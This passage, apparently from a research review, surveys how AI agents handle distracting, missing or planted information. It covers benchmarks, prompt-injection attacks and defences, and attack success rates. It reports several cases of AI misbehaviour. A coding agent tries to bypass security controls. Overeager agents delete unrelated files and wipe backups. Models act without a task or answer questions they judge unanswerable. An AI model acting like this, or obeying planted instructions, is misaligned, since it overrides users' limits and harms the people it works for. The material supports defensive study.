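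Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found signs of the same knowledge in models' internal states. They trained probes to tell from these states whether a model was working on an answerable problem. By the end of the reasoning traces, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. They had told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so the models can't have failed to decline just because they lacked permission.

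Training models to reason may make them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them more tokens to reason with made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at declining. A separate family of open models also declined less often after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The researchers suspect that such rewards encourage models to give a definite answer rather than admit they don't know.

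There is less evidence about surplus information, but it supports the same conclusion. The models in *Reasoning Shift* briefly dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant but still checked their work less. The fruit-counting models considered the simple answer and then abandoned it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images mentioned irrelevant objects more often than their base models did, especially before answering wrongly. In those cases, models often treated the irrelevant object as evidence, so a model that mentions a distractor has not necessarily recognised it as irrelevant.

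Learners also give answers they doubt, but apparently less often. In Grenoble, about 11% of the younger pupils who gave an age said they found the problem odd, as did 36% of the older ones. DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt in at least 95% of the cases where it did not decline to answer. These figures aren't directly comparable, because researchers read the model's whole reasoning trace but had only the pupils' written comments.

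The pupils and models that did notice may have answered for similar reasons. A child in the Berlin study wrote down a number because the class had to answer every question, and a model's training may reward it for doing much the same. If so, changing the reward should change the model's behaviour.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to judge whether a question was answerable before solving it, and to stop if it wasn't. They rewarded the models for declining unanswerable questions and penalised them for declining answerable ones.

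| Result | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B, before / after | Qwen3 30B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45.3% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 72.9% |
| Declined to answer | 18.6% / 88.5% | 21.1% / 72.4% |
| Solved complete problems | 91.8% / 86.8% | 97.5% / 93.4% |

After training, the models declined almost every time they noticed that something was missing. They also began declining complete problems, about 8% of them for one model and 5% for the other.

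Asking for the missing fact, or giving an answer that depends on it, can be more useful than a flat refusal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to prefer these responses. For the circus problem, such a model could reply that Ana has 7 euros less than she started with.

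## Can agents pick out what matters in a cluttered workspace?

Agents can't ignore their workspace, because users often leave out details that only a file or log contains. Error messages can matter too, even when they only show that an action is blocked. Mavali and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI in which a coding agent received the message "Access is denied". The agent concluded that security controls were holding it up and tried to bypass them. It should have accepted the limit and looked for another way to do its job.

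What is relevant also changes as an agent works. *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that watch and listen to a computer, calls the resulting difficulty "sequential distraction". A notification may be clutter at one step and the thing to click at the next. A pupil who misreads a word problem still has the same text to work from, but each wrong click changes what an agent sees next, so early mistakes lead to later ones.

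### A useful note beside a useless one

Mavali and colleagues built the Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB) to test whether agents use what they need and leave the rest alone. They started with the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works through a command line to do things like recover lost changes to a website or build an old graphics program. They then altered each task in three steps:

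1. They cut details from the user's request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task.
2. They put the missing details back as a cue, in a file or command output that agents tend to read during the task.
3. In the same place, they added a distractor, an instruction to do something harmless and unnecessary, such as saving a list of installed software.

Four reviewers examined every task, and the team revised 60 of the 89 in response. The paper reports excluding six tasks that Opus 4.7 could still solve without the cue, although its distractor counts seem to cover all 89.

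Each agent gets three scores:

- **Cue utilisation (U)** is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task after the cue has appeared in its context. It covers only tasks that the agent can complete with full instructions.
- **Distraction resistance (R)** is the share of runs in which the agent does not carry out the distractor after it has appeared.
- **Task alignment (T)** is U × R.

GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks that count towards U but carried out 73% of the distractors it came across, so its task alignment is 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23. Claude Opus 4.7 completed slightly fewer of those tasks (77%) but carried out only 6% of the distractors, so its task alignment is 0.77 × 0.94 = 0.72. The table shows the results for all ten models as percentages.

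| Model | Original tasks completed | U | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| GLM-5 | 53 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45 | 63 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 64 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 57 | 34 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 61 | 45 | 28 |
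| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

Skill at the original tasks predicted task alignment (T) poorly. Qwen 3.6 completed the fewest original tasks but had the second-highest T. When agents failed, they usually acted on the distractor as well as doing the user's task.

Multiplying U by R gives the share of fully successful runs only if the two are independent. Mavali and colleagues also counted fully successful runs directly, among tasks the agent could do. By this count, Claude's share was still 72%, but GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 9% to 3%. So most agents were even less selective than T indicates. Perhaps when an agent ignores the distractor, it often misses the cue as well.

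In the database-recovery task described earlier, GPT-5.5 treated the line about saving the kernel version as another requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a "secondary task". Claude ignored it because it was "not from the user". But the note about the log didn't come from the user either, and Claude acted on it, so this can't be Claude's whole rule. The study doesn't explain why Claude did so much better than the others.

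Developers have since released successors to several of these models. According to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude 5 Fable completed 80.4% of the original tasks in June 2026 with the agent software that Mavali and colleagues used. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports 84% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. Researchers do not seem to have published TAB scores for these two models, and GPT-5.5's result is a good reason not to guess them from the scores on the original tasks.

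### What makes a distractor tempting?

Mavali and colleagues wrote three versions of each distractor. All three asked for the same action but gave different reasons for it. For the task of recovering lost changes to a website, the action was to list the installed Python packages. One version cited a general policy and didn't mention the website. Another said the list would help with troubleshooting "this web application repository". The main version, which produced the scores above, said the list would support "the restoration of recent edits to the personal site".

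MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of the general distractors, 68% of those that fitted the project and 50% of those that fitted the task. Qwen 3.6 showed the same trend. In the website example, the distractor that fitted the task was also the most politely worded, while the general one was presented as backed by a policy. These two models, at least, therefore appear to be distracted more by text that seems relevant than by text that sounds official.

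The cue also made these models more likely to carry out the distractor. When the researchers removed the cue but left the distractor, the rate fell by 9 to 19 percentage points. An agent that has just found what it was looking for may treat the next line as part of the same message.

The distractor's location made less difference. Agents carried out 66% of the distractors they met in command output, 53% in code comments and 73% in data files, although the locations varied between tasks. The rate was only 11% for images, videos and other binary files, probably because models couldn't reliably read the text in them.

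In a workspace, as in word problems, irrelevant information is more distracting when it resembles what the task requires. A package list can distract an agent that is restoring a website, much as pens can distract a pupil who is counting crayons.

### Filters that remove the cue as well

Mavali and colleagues tested whether six defences against prompt injection would also help with TAB's harmless distractors:

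- Soft Instruction Control (SIC) has a language model rewrite every tool output to take out anything that reads like an instruction.
- PromptArmor does this only when a model first detects an instruction.
- Firewall has a model remove instructions that have nothing to do with the user's task.
- Task Shield has a model list the instructions in each output and rate how much each one contributes to the task. It then warns the agent about any that contribute nothing.
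- Spotlighting puts markers around each output and tells the agent to treat everything between them as data.
- Repeat User Prompt (RUP) restates the user's request after every output, with a warning not to follow instructions in the output.

The table gives percentages. The second and third columns cover all runs, whether or not the cue and distractor appeared.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini: distractors carried out | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini: T | MiniMax M2.7: T | Qwen 3.6: T |
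|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| SIC | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| PromptArmor | 43.2 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Firewall | 18.4 | 24.1 | 31.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Task Shield | 7.2 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Spotlighting | 28.4 | 34.1 | 37.0 | 40.5 | 35.7 |
| RUP | 15.1 | 30.2 | 51.1 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

SIC, the filter described earlier, removed the cues along with the distractors because it looks for instructions, and cues are often instructions too.

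Five of the six defences raised T for GPT-5.4 mini, and two of them more than tripled it. Mavali and colleagues' conclusion that current defences largely fail to improve task alignment is therefore too pessimistic for this model. However, they ran each defence only once with it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Task Shield and Firewall performed very poorly with the other two models. The distractor appeared in only 6% to 7% of those runs, compared with about 84% without a defence, so most runs seem to have broken down before the agent reached the relevant file, not because the defences confused cues with distractors. Task Shield relies on the defended model to judge relevance, which may explain why it worked with one model and not the others.

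RUP removes nothing from the agent's context. Taken literally, its warning would rule out acting on cues as well as distractors, but GPT-5.4 mini used the cues about as often with RUP (63.6%) as without it (63.1%). Perhaps the repeated request gave the model something to check each new instruction against. RUP raised T by about 8 points with MiniMax but left it unchanged with Qwen, so not every model gets this benefit.

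### Is a harmless extra task a mistake?

An agent that recovers the database and also saves the kernel version has done everything the user wanted and created one small extra file. It is like a pupil who answers the crayon problem correctly and then uses the margin to work out the number of pens.

Agents are often right to follow such notes. Software projects contain many instructions that nobody repeats in a request, such as a reminder to run the tests before saving a change, and users generally want agents to follow them. Some TAB distractors look much like these instructions, so a low R may partly reflect a habit that is useful elsewhere.

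An agent has less excuse for following some of TAB's other distractors, such as instructions to register a login key, schedule a recurring job or install a script that runs whenever someone saves changes. The test versions are harmless, but real ones could give a stranger access or leave code running long after the task ends. An agent that follows such instructions without questioning their purpose is trusting that whoever wrote them meant well.

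Agents also do extra work that nobody has suggested. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe agents that responded to harmless requests by deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of login details or rewriting settings the user had never mentioned. In one comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it.

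Qu and colleagues think that the statement made the agent match its wording and stop working out the boundaries itself. The result could also be good news, since it suggests that agents respect limits users state, but users can't list every file in advance. Having agents ask for permission may also help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the study's roughly 7,500 runs and reports that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped much less than more permissive products.

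*SNARE* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as completing the task and also taking unauthorised actions. By that standard, an unrequested action is a mistake if the user wouldn't have allowed it. A user would usually let an agent save a version number in the project folder, but wouldn't let it register a login key. R counts both as equally bad, so it is better read as a measure of how readily an agent acts on irrelevant instructions than of how much damage it does. In doubtful cases, it is safer for the agent to leave the instruction alone and mention it to the user, which TAB would count as resisting the distractor.

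### Acting when the task says "xxxx"

An agent has to compare an instruction with its task to judge whether the instruction is relevant. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents need a task before they act. They took 400 situations from the middle of recorded attempts at simulated household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They replaced the task with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the available choices.

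The instructions allowed the models to ask the user a question instead of acting. Each of five models responded ten times to every situation. The table shows the percentage of responses in which a model acted without asking about the task.

| Model | Chores | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
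| Qwen3 32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Models acted more readily when the next step was obvious from their surroundings. If an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, opening the safe seems natural. GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in household situations like this, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

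Some of these actions are reasonable. Opening a drawer could help with many tasks, and a person who finds a half-finished job can often guess what it is. Buying something without a stated goal is harder to justify. In one shopping example, the last recorded action selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5 Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, but that the user must have wanted grey because it had just selected grey. It then bought the curtains.

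Models often noticed the problem but carried on, as reasoning models do with unanswerable word problems. In 920 of its 960 shopping actions, DeepSeek acknowledged that the requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, labeled all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

### Training an agent to depend on its task

Liu and colleagues suspected that ordinary fine-tuning encourages this behaviour. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce recorded actions, which it can predict either by checking what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of actions so far. Both methods give the same answer on the recorded examples, much as a learner with a predictable textbook can reach the same answer by picturing the story or by following a keyword.

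The researchers fine-tuned seven open models and tracked their attention. Overall, attention to the task description fell during training, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention alone doesn't show what a model relies on, so they also changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong. If the recorded shopper had chosen blue, for instance, the new task might ask for red. In most settings, models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on.

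Training on examples that restated the task before each action didn't solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put a phone in a drawer.

The proposed remedy is called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the cost of predicting the recorded response, and this cost is low when the model gives the response a high probability. TPNLL calculates the cost twice, once with the real task and once with a similar but different task, and leaves everything else unchanged. It then divides the second cost by the first:

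task ratio = cost with the other task ÷ cost with the real task

A ratio of 1 means that changing the task made no difference to the cost. TPNLL adds a penalty when the ratio falls below its value before fine-tuning:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log(starting ratio) − log(current ratio))

Suppose the model's loss on the response starts at 1.0 given the real task and 2.0 given the other task, a ratio of 2. Training lowers the losses to 0.2 and 0.3. The model now predicts the response better, but the ratio has fallen to 1.5, so the penalty is 0.3 × (log 2 − log 1.5), or about 0.09. If the losses had fallen to 0.2 and 0.5, the ratio would have risen to 2.5 and there would be no penalty.

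Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on kinds of tasks and products that were not in the training data. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed across the three environments.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | TPNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 40.1 |

TPNLL also made Qwen3 8B less likely to repeat a recorded action after the task changed. But it worked only when the alternative task was similar to the real one. Random alternatives gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the comparison taught the model little. The gains are useful but modest, and come from small models that still failed about half the tasks or more.

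An agent misreading its surroundings is a separate cause of errors. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked models to choose an agent's next action in 19,663 situations and separately asked factual questions about each one, such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 11.6% of situations, but in 85% of those cases it had answered every factual question correctly.

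Misreading was harmful but rare for GPT-6.1, which answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations. Its error rate was about 10% in those situations and 30% when it got at least one fact wrong. Because misreading was so rare, most of its errors would follow correct reading even if misreading did a lot of harm. JEV is a fast model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. Stating the next sub-goal raised its accuracy on household tasks by 16 points, while supplying facts raised it by at most 5.

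### Long and noisy histories

Much of the clutter in an agent's context comes from its own earlier work. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem. Agents usually shorten their context through compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on pairs of linked web tasks. An agent might look up a theme park and later have to find that park's map. Between the two tasks, the researchers inserted records of unrelated ones. With 150,000 tokens of history, o4-mini's success rate fell from 46.2% to 21.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 44.4% to 2.7%.

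When agents failed to return to the right website, they usually carried on with the last unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants. Chung and colleagues had started the agents on the web page where that task ended, so some of the failures may come from the starting page rather than the length of the history.

Newer models also perform worse with long histories, though the drop appears smaller. In *No Reset* (2026), agents worked through a series of coding tasks and kept up to 900,000 tokens of their earlier work. GPT-5.4 ended up 4.3 points below its baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 7.1 points below, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 15.1 points below. On another set of tasks, shortening the history more aggressively, to at most 32,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points, even when agents did each task separately.

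Losing the history can hurt agents' work because they forget what they have done. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. Agents then repeated finished work, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30.

Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. As tasks got longer, success fell faster when agents had a shortened history than when they had the full one. The tasks were artificial and had at most 32 steps, and the models were mostly small or old, so this doesn't rule out harm from histories of hundreds of thousands of tokens. But it is another reason to be wary of simply cutting old text.

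Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), in *SKILL.state*, tested irrelevant material more directly. Gemini 3 Flash managed a simulated warehouse for 50 steps while the researchers added 5, 20 or 50 irrelevant events per step, such as system status messages. They compared four ways of giving the model information about earlier steps. Their own method, SKILL.state, keeps only the instructions, the latest observation and a structured record of the current situation. The table shows the share of correct actions.

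| What the model received | 5 events | 20 events | 50 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Summary and recent steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Full history and structured record | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Structured record only (SKILL.state) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An up-to-date record seems to have contributed more to the success of Badhe and colleagues' method than removing irrelevant events did. They credit the method's success to keeping those events out of later prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with both the full history and a structured record did just as well. That agent still had the irrelevant events in its context, but it didn't have to search through them to find the current state.

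This test used one model in one artificial setting, and someone has to decide in advance what the record should contain. A summary was much less reliable in a test of customer service for a shop, where the agent using it succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 48.2% for full history and 58.3% for SKILL.state.

Information that was once correct can also mislead an agent after it goes out of date. In a case from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 had saved a warning that the system had rejected a remembered identifier for a record. In a later task the identifier worked, but GPT-5.4 spent most of its budget checking three records and delivered only one of the four updates. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro had a similar warning, but it checked only the record in question and delivered all four. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered all four without checking, but they apparently had no such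 warning.

Irrelevant information may be one of the milder problems for agents. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of noise to tests of 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found an average accuracy drop of 20.8%. Tools that failed and users who contradicted themselves did the most damage, while unneeded information in tool outputs did relatively little, so the average drop is a poor measure of distraction. Reasoning models were generally no more robust than others, and they often built elaborate explanations around the noise.

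### Crowded screens

Agents that operate phones and computers through the screen encounter clutter that wasn't written for them. *Caution for the Environment* tested four common kinds, which *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) lists as pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chats. A user's own content can also distract an agent. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) describe an agent that had to check the delivery of an order but tapped the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button.

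In one study, researchers filled the same apps with content suited to different invented users and gave six open agents the same requests. On screens that look alike for every user, the agents achieved 75% to 86% of the intermediate goals they got far enough to attempt. On screens with a user's own content, they achieved 65% to 71%, and they often failed by choosing the wrong item. Each agent completed about half of the tasks overall, but succeeded for every user on only 17% to 26% of the requests.

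The comparison between screens doesn't isolate distraction. On a screen that looks the same for everyone, the agent may only have to tap a standard button, while on a personal one it may have to find one post among many. A fairer test would keep the same target and vary only how closely the other items resembled it.

Park and colleagues trained an agent on these differences by having it attempt the same task on two users' phones and rewarding the attempts that reached goals the others missed. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the agent's success from 74.6% to 92.3% on shared screens, but only from 67.6% to 71.9% on personal screens. The extra training raised success on personal screens to 77.7%, and the agent's overall success with users it had not trained on rose from 55.1% to 64.5%.

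## What changes when someone plants the misleading content?

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the ingredients for leek soup from a recipe site to a shopping list. The site's owner has added a line asking AI agents to give the recipe five stars. If the agent copies the ingredients and also leaves a five-star rating, the prompt injection has worked.

The same trick can do much more harm than a fake rating. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an agent summarises an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker can send that email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

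If agents ignore the line about five stars, the site's owner can rewrite it so that rating the recipe sounds like part of copying the recipe. The owner can also keep rewriting the line as developers improve their defences.

The owner needs only one version to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

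1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Relevance and authority

An agent can filter out much everyday clutter by asking whether each item is relevant to its task. When someone has planted misleading text, the agent also has to judge who any instructions in it come from. An instruction is authorised if it comes from someone entitled to direct the agent, usually the user or the company that built the application. A user can also authorise the instructions in a file, for instance by asking the agent to work through a to-do list.

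The earlier database task shows how relevance and authority combine. The table adds one invented item, a user request to save the kernel version.

| Source | Bears on recovering the records | Has nothing to do with the records |
|---|---|---|
| User | Request to recover the records: do it | Request to save the kernel version: do it |
| File | Note that the log needs fixing: check it and use it | Line about saving the kernel version: leave it alone |

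The user's request about the kernel version and the one in the file could have identical wording, yet the agent should carry out the user's and ignore the file's. The agent can't tell them apart by relevance, because neither helps to recover the records.

The agent still needs the file's note about the log, but if it followed every note that seemed relevant, it would be easy to attack, because the attacker chooses the wording. It therefore has to treat the note as a claim from an unknown source. It can check whether the log is damaged and consider whether the user would want it repaired. Checking matters even more when someone plants a false fact, such as the wrong number of records, because the agent then has no instruction to refuse.

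School word problems match only the top row of the table. They come from a single authority, the teacher or the textbook, so a pupil has no reason to ask who wrote the sentence about the pens. Even in that row the comparison is incomplete, because the pupil should ignore the pens, while an agent should still carry out an unrelated request from the user.

The closest school equivalent is a trick question, in which a teacher adds irrelevant pens to a problem to catch careless readers. But the teacher wants pupils to learn from the mistake and gains nothing if they make it. Pupils can also see that the pens are irrelevant by rereading the problem, while an agent can reread a web page many times without learning who wrote each line.

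A closer comparison would be a classmate who slips an extra page into the exam paper, with instructions to copy all answers onto a loose sheet and pass it to the back row. To spot this, a pupil would have to know who sets the exam and what that person would never ask for, and being good at mathematics wouldn't help.

### How often do planted instructions work?

Much of the evidence comes from public competitions to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate policies. Some participants attacked as the user, and others planted text in outside material, which worked more often. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but every model eventually failed on every type of violation the organisers had chosen. When the researchers reran a selection of the attacks, a single attempt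 produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them for most models.

A later competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested only planted text. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in about half of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can sometimes reuse a strategy on a new target.

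The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in such competitions, choosing 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. The next table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. The versions of Claude in the table had general safety filters but none designed for prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
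|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The lowest attack success rate for another company's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts (Gemini 3.7 Flash), and most were between 24% and 53%. If a 0.1% success rate held for real email, an attacker who wrote to a thousand people could still expect about one success.

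Scores on this benchmark also depend on which attacks it contains. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July. The September figure of 4.8% comes from a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, so the rate probably rose because the test got harder, not because the model got worse.

To test what happens when an attacker adapts, which a fixed set of attacks can't do, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned before acting. The last column shows results with a safeguard that inspects tool outputs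 for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5 against the older attacker and slightly less safe against the stronger one. The safeguard blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on three of the four models, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

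Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This is a fair point about attacks on a single company, but it applies less to someone who sends one message to many people, since each recipient sees only one attempt.

Some of the answers counted in the Fable 5.1 figures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter judges a request to be risky for cybersecurity. The stronger attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, with no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter may have passed it mainly the weaker ones. Anthropic attributes nearly all of Fable 5.1's advantage over Fable 5 in this test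 to Opus 4.8 answering in its place.

The type of task also matters. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks far more reliably than others.

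By September, planted content misled Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 2,800 attempts on graphical screens. But the two successes came in different scenarios, so attackers who made 200 attempts at each of the 14 scenarios succeeded in 2 of them.

Results for web browsing have also improved. When attackers had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with new safeguards. In the later Fable 5.1 test, attackers had 10 attempts in each of 110 environments. They succeeded 2.6% of the time without safeguards and never with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming material and the model's actions. Anthropic had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the result with those safeguards doesn't show how well the system would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

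OpenAI's figures are in a similar range. In tests it published in August 2026, planted instructions succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in an average of 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

### Pop-ups, advertisements and manipulative pages

A web page can mislead an agent without giving it an order. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added deceptive pop-ups to two existing sets of computer tasks. They say that people would normally recognise and ignore such pop-ups, but the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success rate fell by 47%. Asking the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help, and neither did labelling the pop-ups as advertisements.

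Those models are now old, and there don't seem to be comparable success rates for ordinary advertisements, where the advertiser wants a click but not control of the agent. The closest evidence is that the notice, a label people use to filter out advertising, made little difference to these agents.

Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by ticking the box for a paid extra in advance. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that all the web agents it tested were highly susceptible to them, on both invented and real pages. On control versions without the dark patterns, the leading agents completed over 99% of the tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns caused the failures, not the difficulty of the tasks. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant.

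Dark patterns also become more effective in combination. According to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the more of them a site contained, the more likely an agent was to fall for at least one. Chance would produce some of this effect, as it does with repeated attacks. But agents also began to fall for patterns they had previously resisted, so the patterns seem to reinforce each other.

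In one of the paper's experiments, three of the six agents never fell for a particular pop-up, but they never completed the task either. The other three completed the task at least some of the time and sometimes fell for the pop-up. The paper suggests that a pop-up that gets in the way may work better on agents that can recognise and understand it. An agent can therefore have a low rate of deception simply because it is too weak to use the page.

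Rules about whose instructions to follow offer an agent little protection from dark patterns. When a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket, the user is sending it to the seller's site, where it has to press the seller's buttons to complete the purchase. A pre-ticked box for insurance is part of the purchase form, so it looks relevant to the task. The agent has to notice that the seller's interests differ from the user's.

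### Defences based on the source of the text

The source of the text is more useful against planted instructions. Developers can train a model on conversations with conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked source, using a ranking such as the OpenAI one described earlier.

This works only if the model can identify where each piece of text came from. An application can label a web page as a tool output. But if a user copies an email into the chat and asks for a summary, the email becomes part of the user's own message, and the model has to infer its source from the wording alone.

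Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have trouble with malicious instructions planted in text that users paste in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's results are similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but notes one exception to the general improvement. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes more of the card, explains that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of the change.

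Even a clear label may not be enough. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which someone posing as the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and in 3.77% of attacks that planted instructions in tool outputs. The attacks may have differed in difficulty, but the gap may also exist because tool outputs contain material the agent needs, so it can't ignore them entirely.

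It is unclear how much this training reduces a model's usefulness, because developers combine it with everything else they teach the model. The most likely loss is that the model becomes too dismissive of tool outputs and ignores things like the note about the damaged log. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that such training also offers no guarantee, since an attacker who adapts can still get past it.

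Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text as data, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's task completion by less than 2 points in the Task Alignment Benchmark. But the benchmark's distractors were harmless and didn't adapt. With spotlighting, the model that reads the untrusted text also still decides whether to obey it.

A system called CaMeL takes that decision away from the model that reads the text. For the soup recipe, it would work roughly like this:

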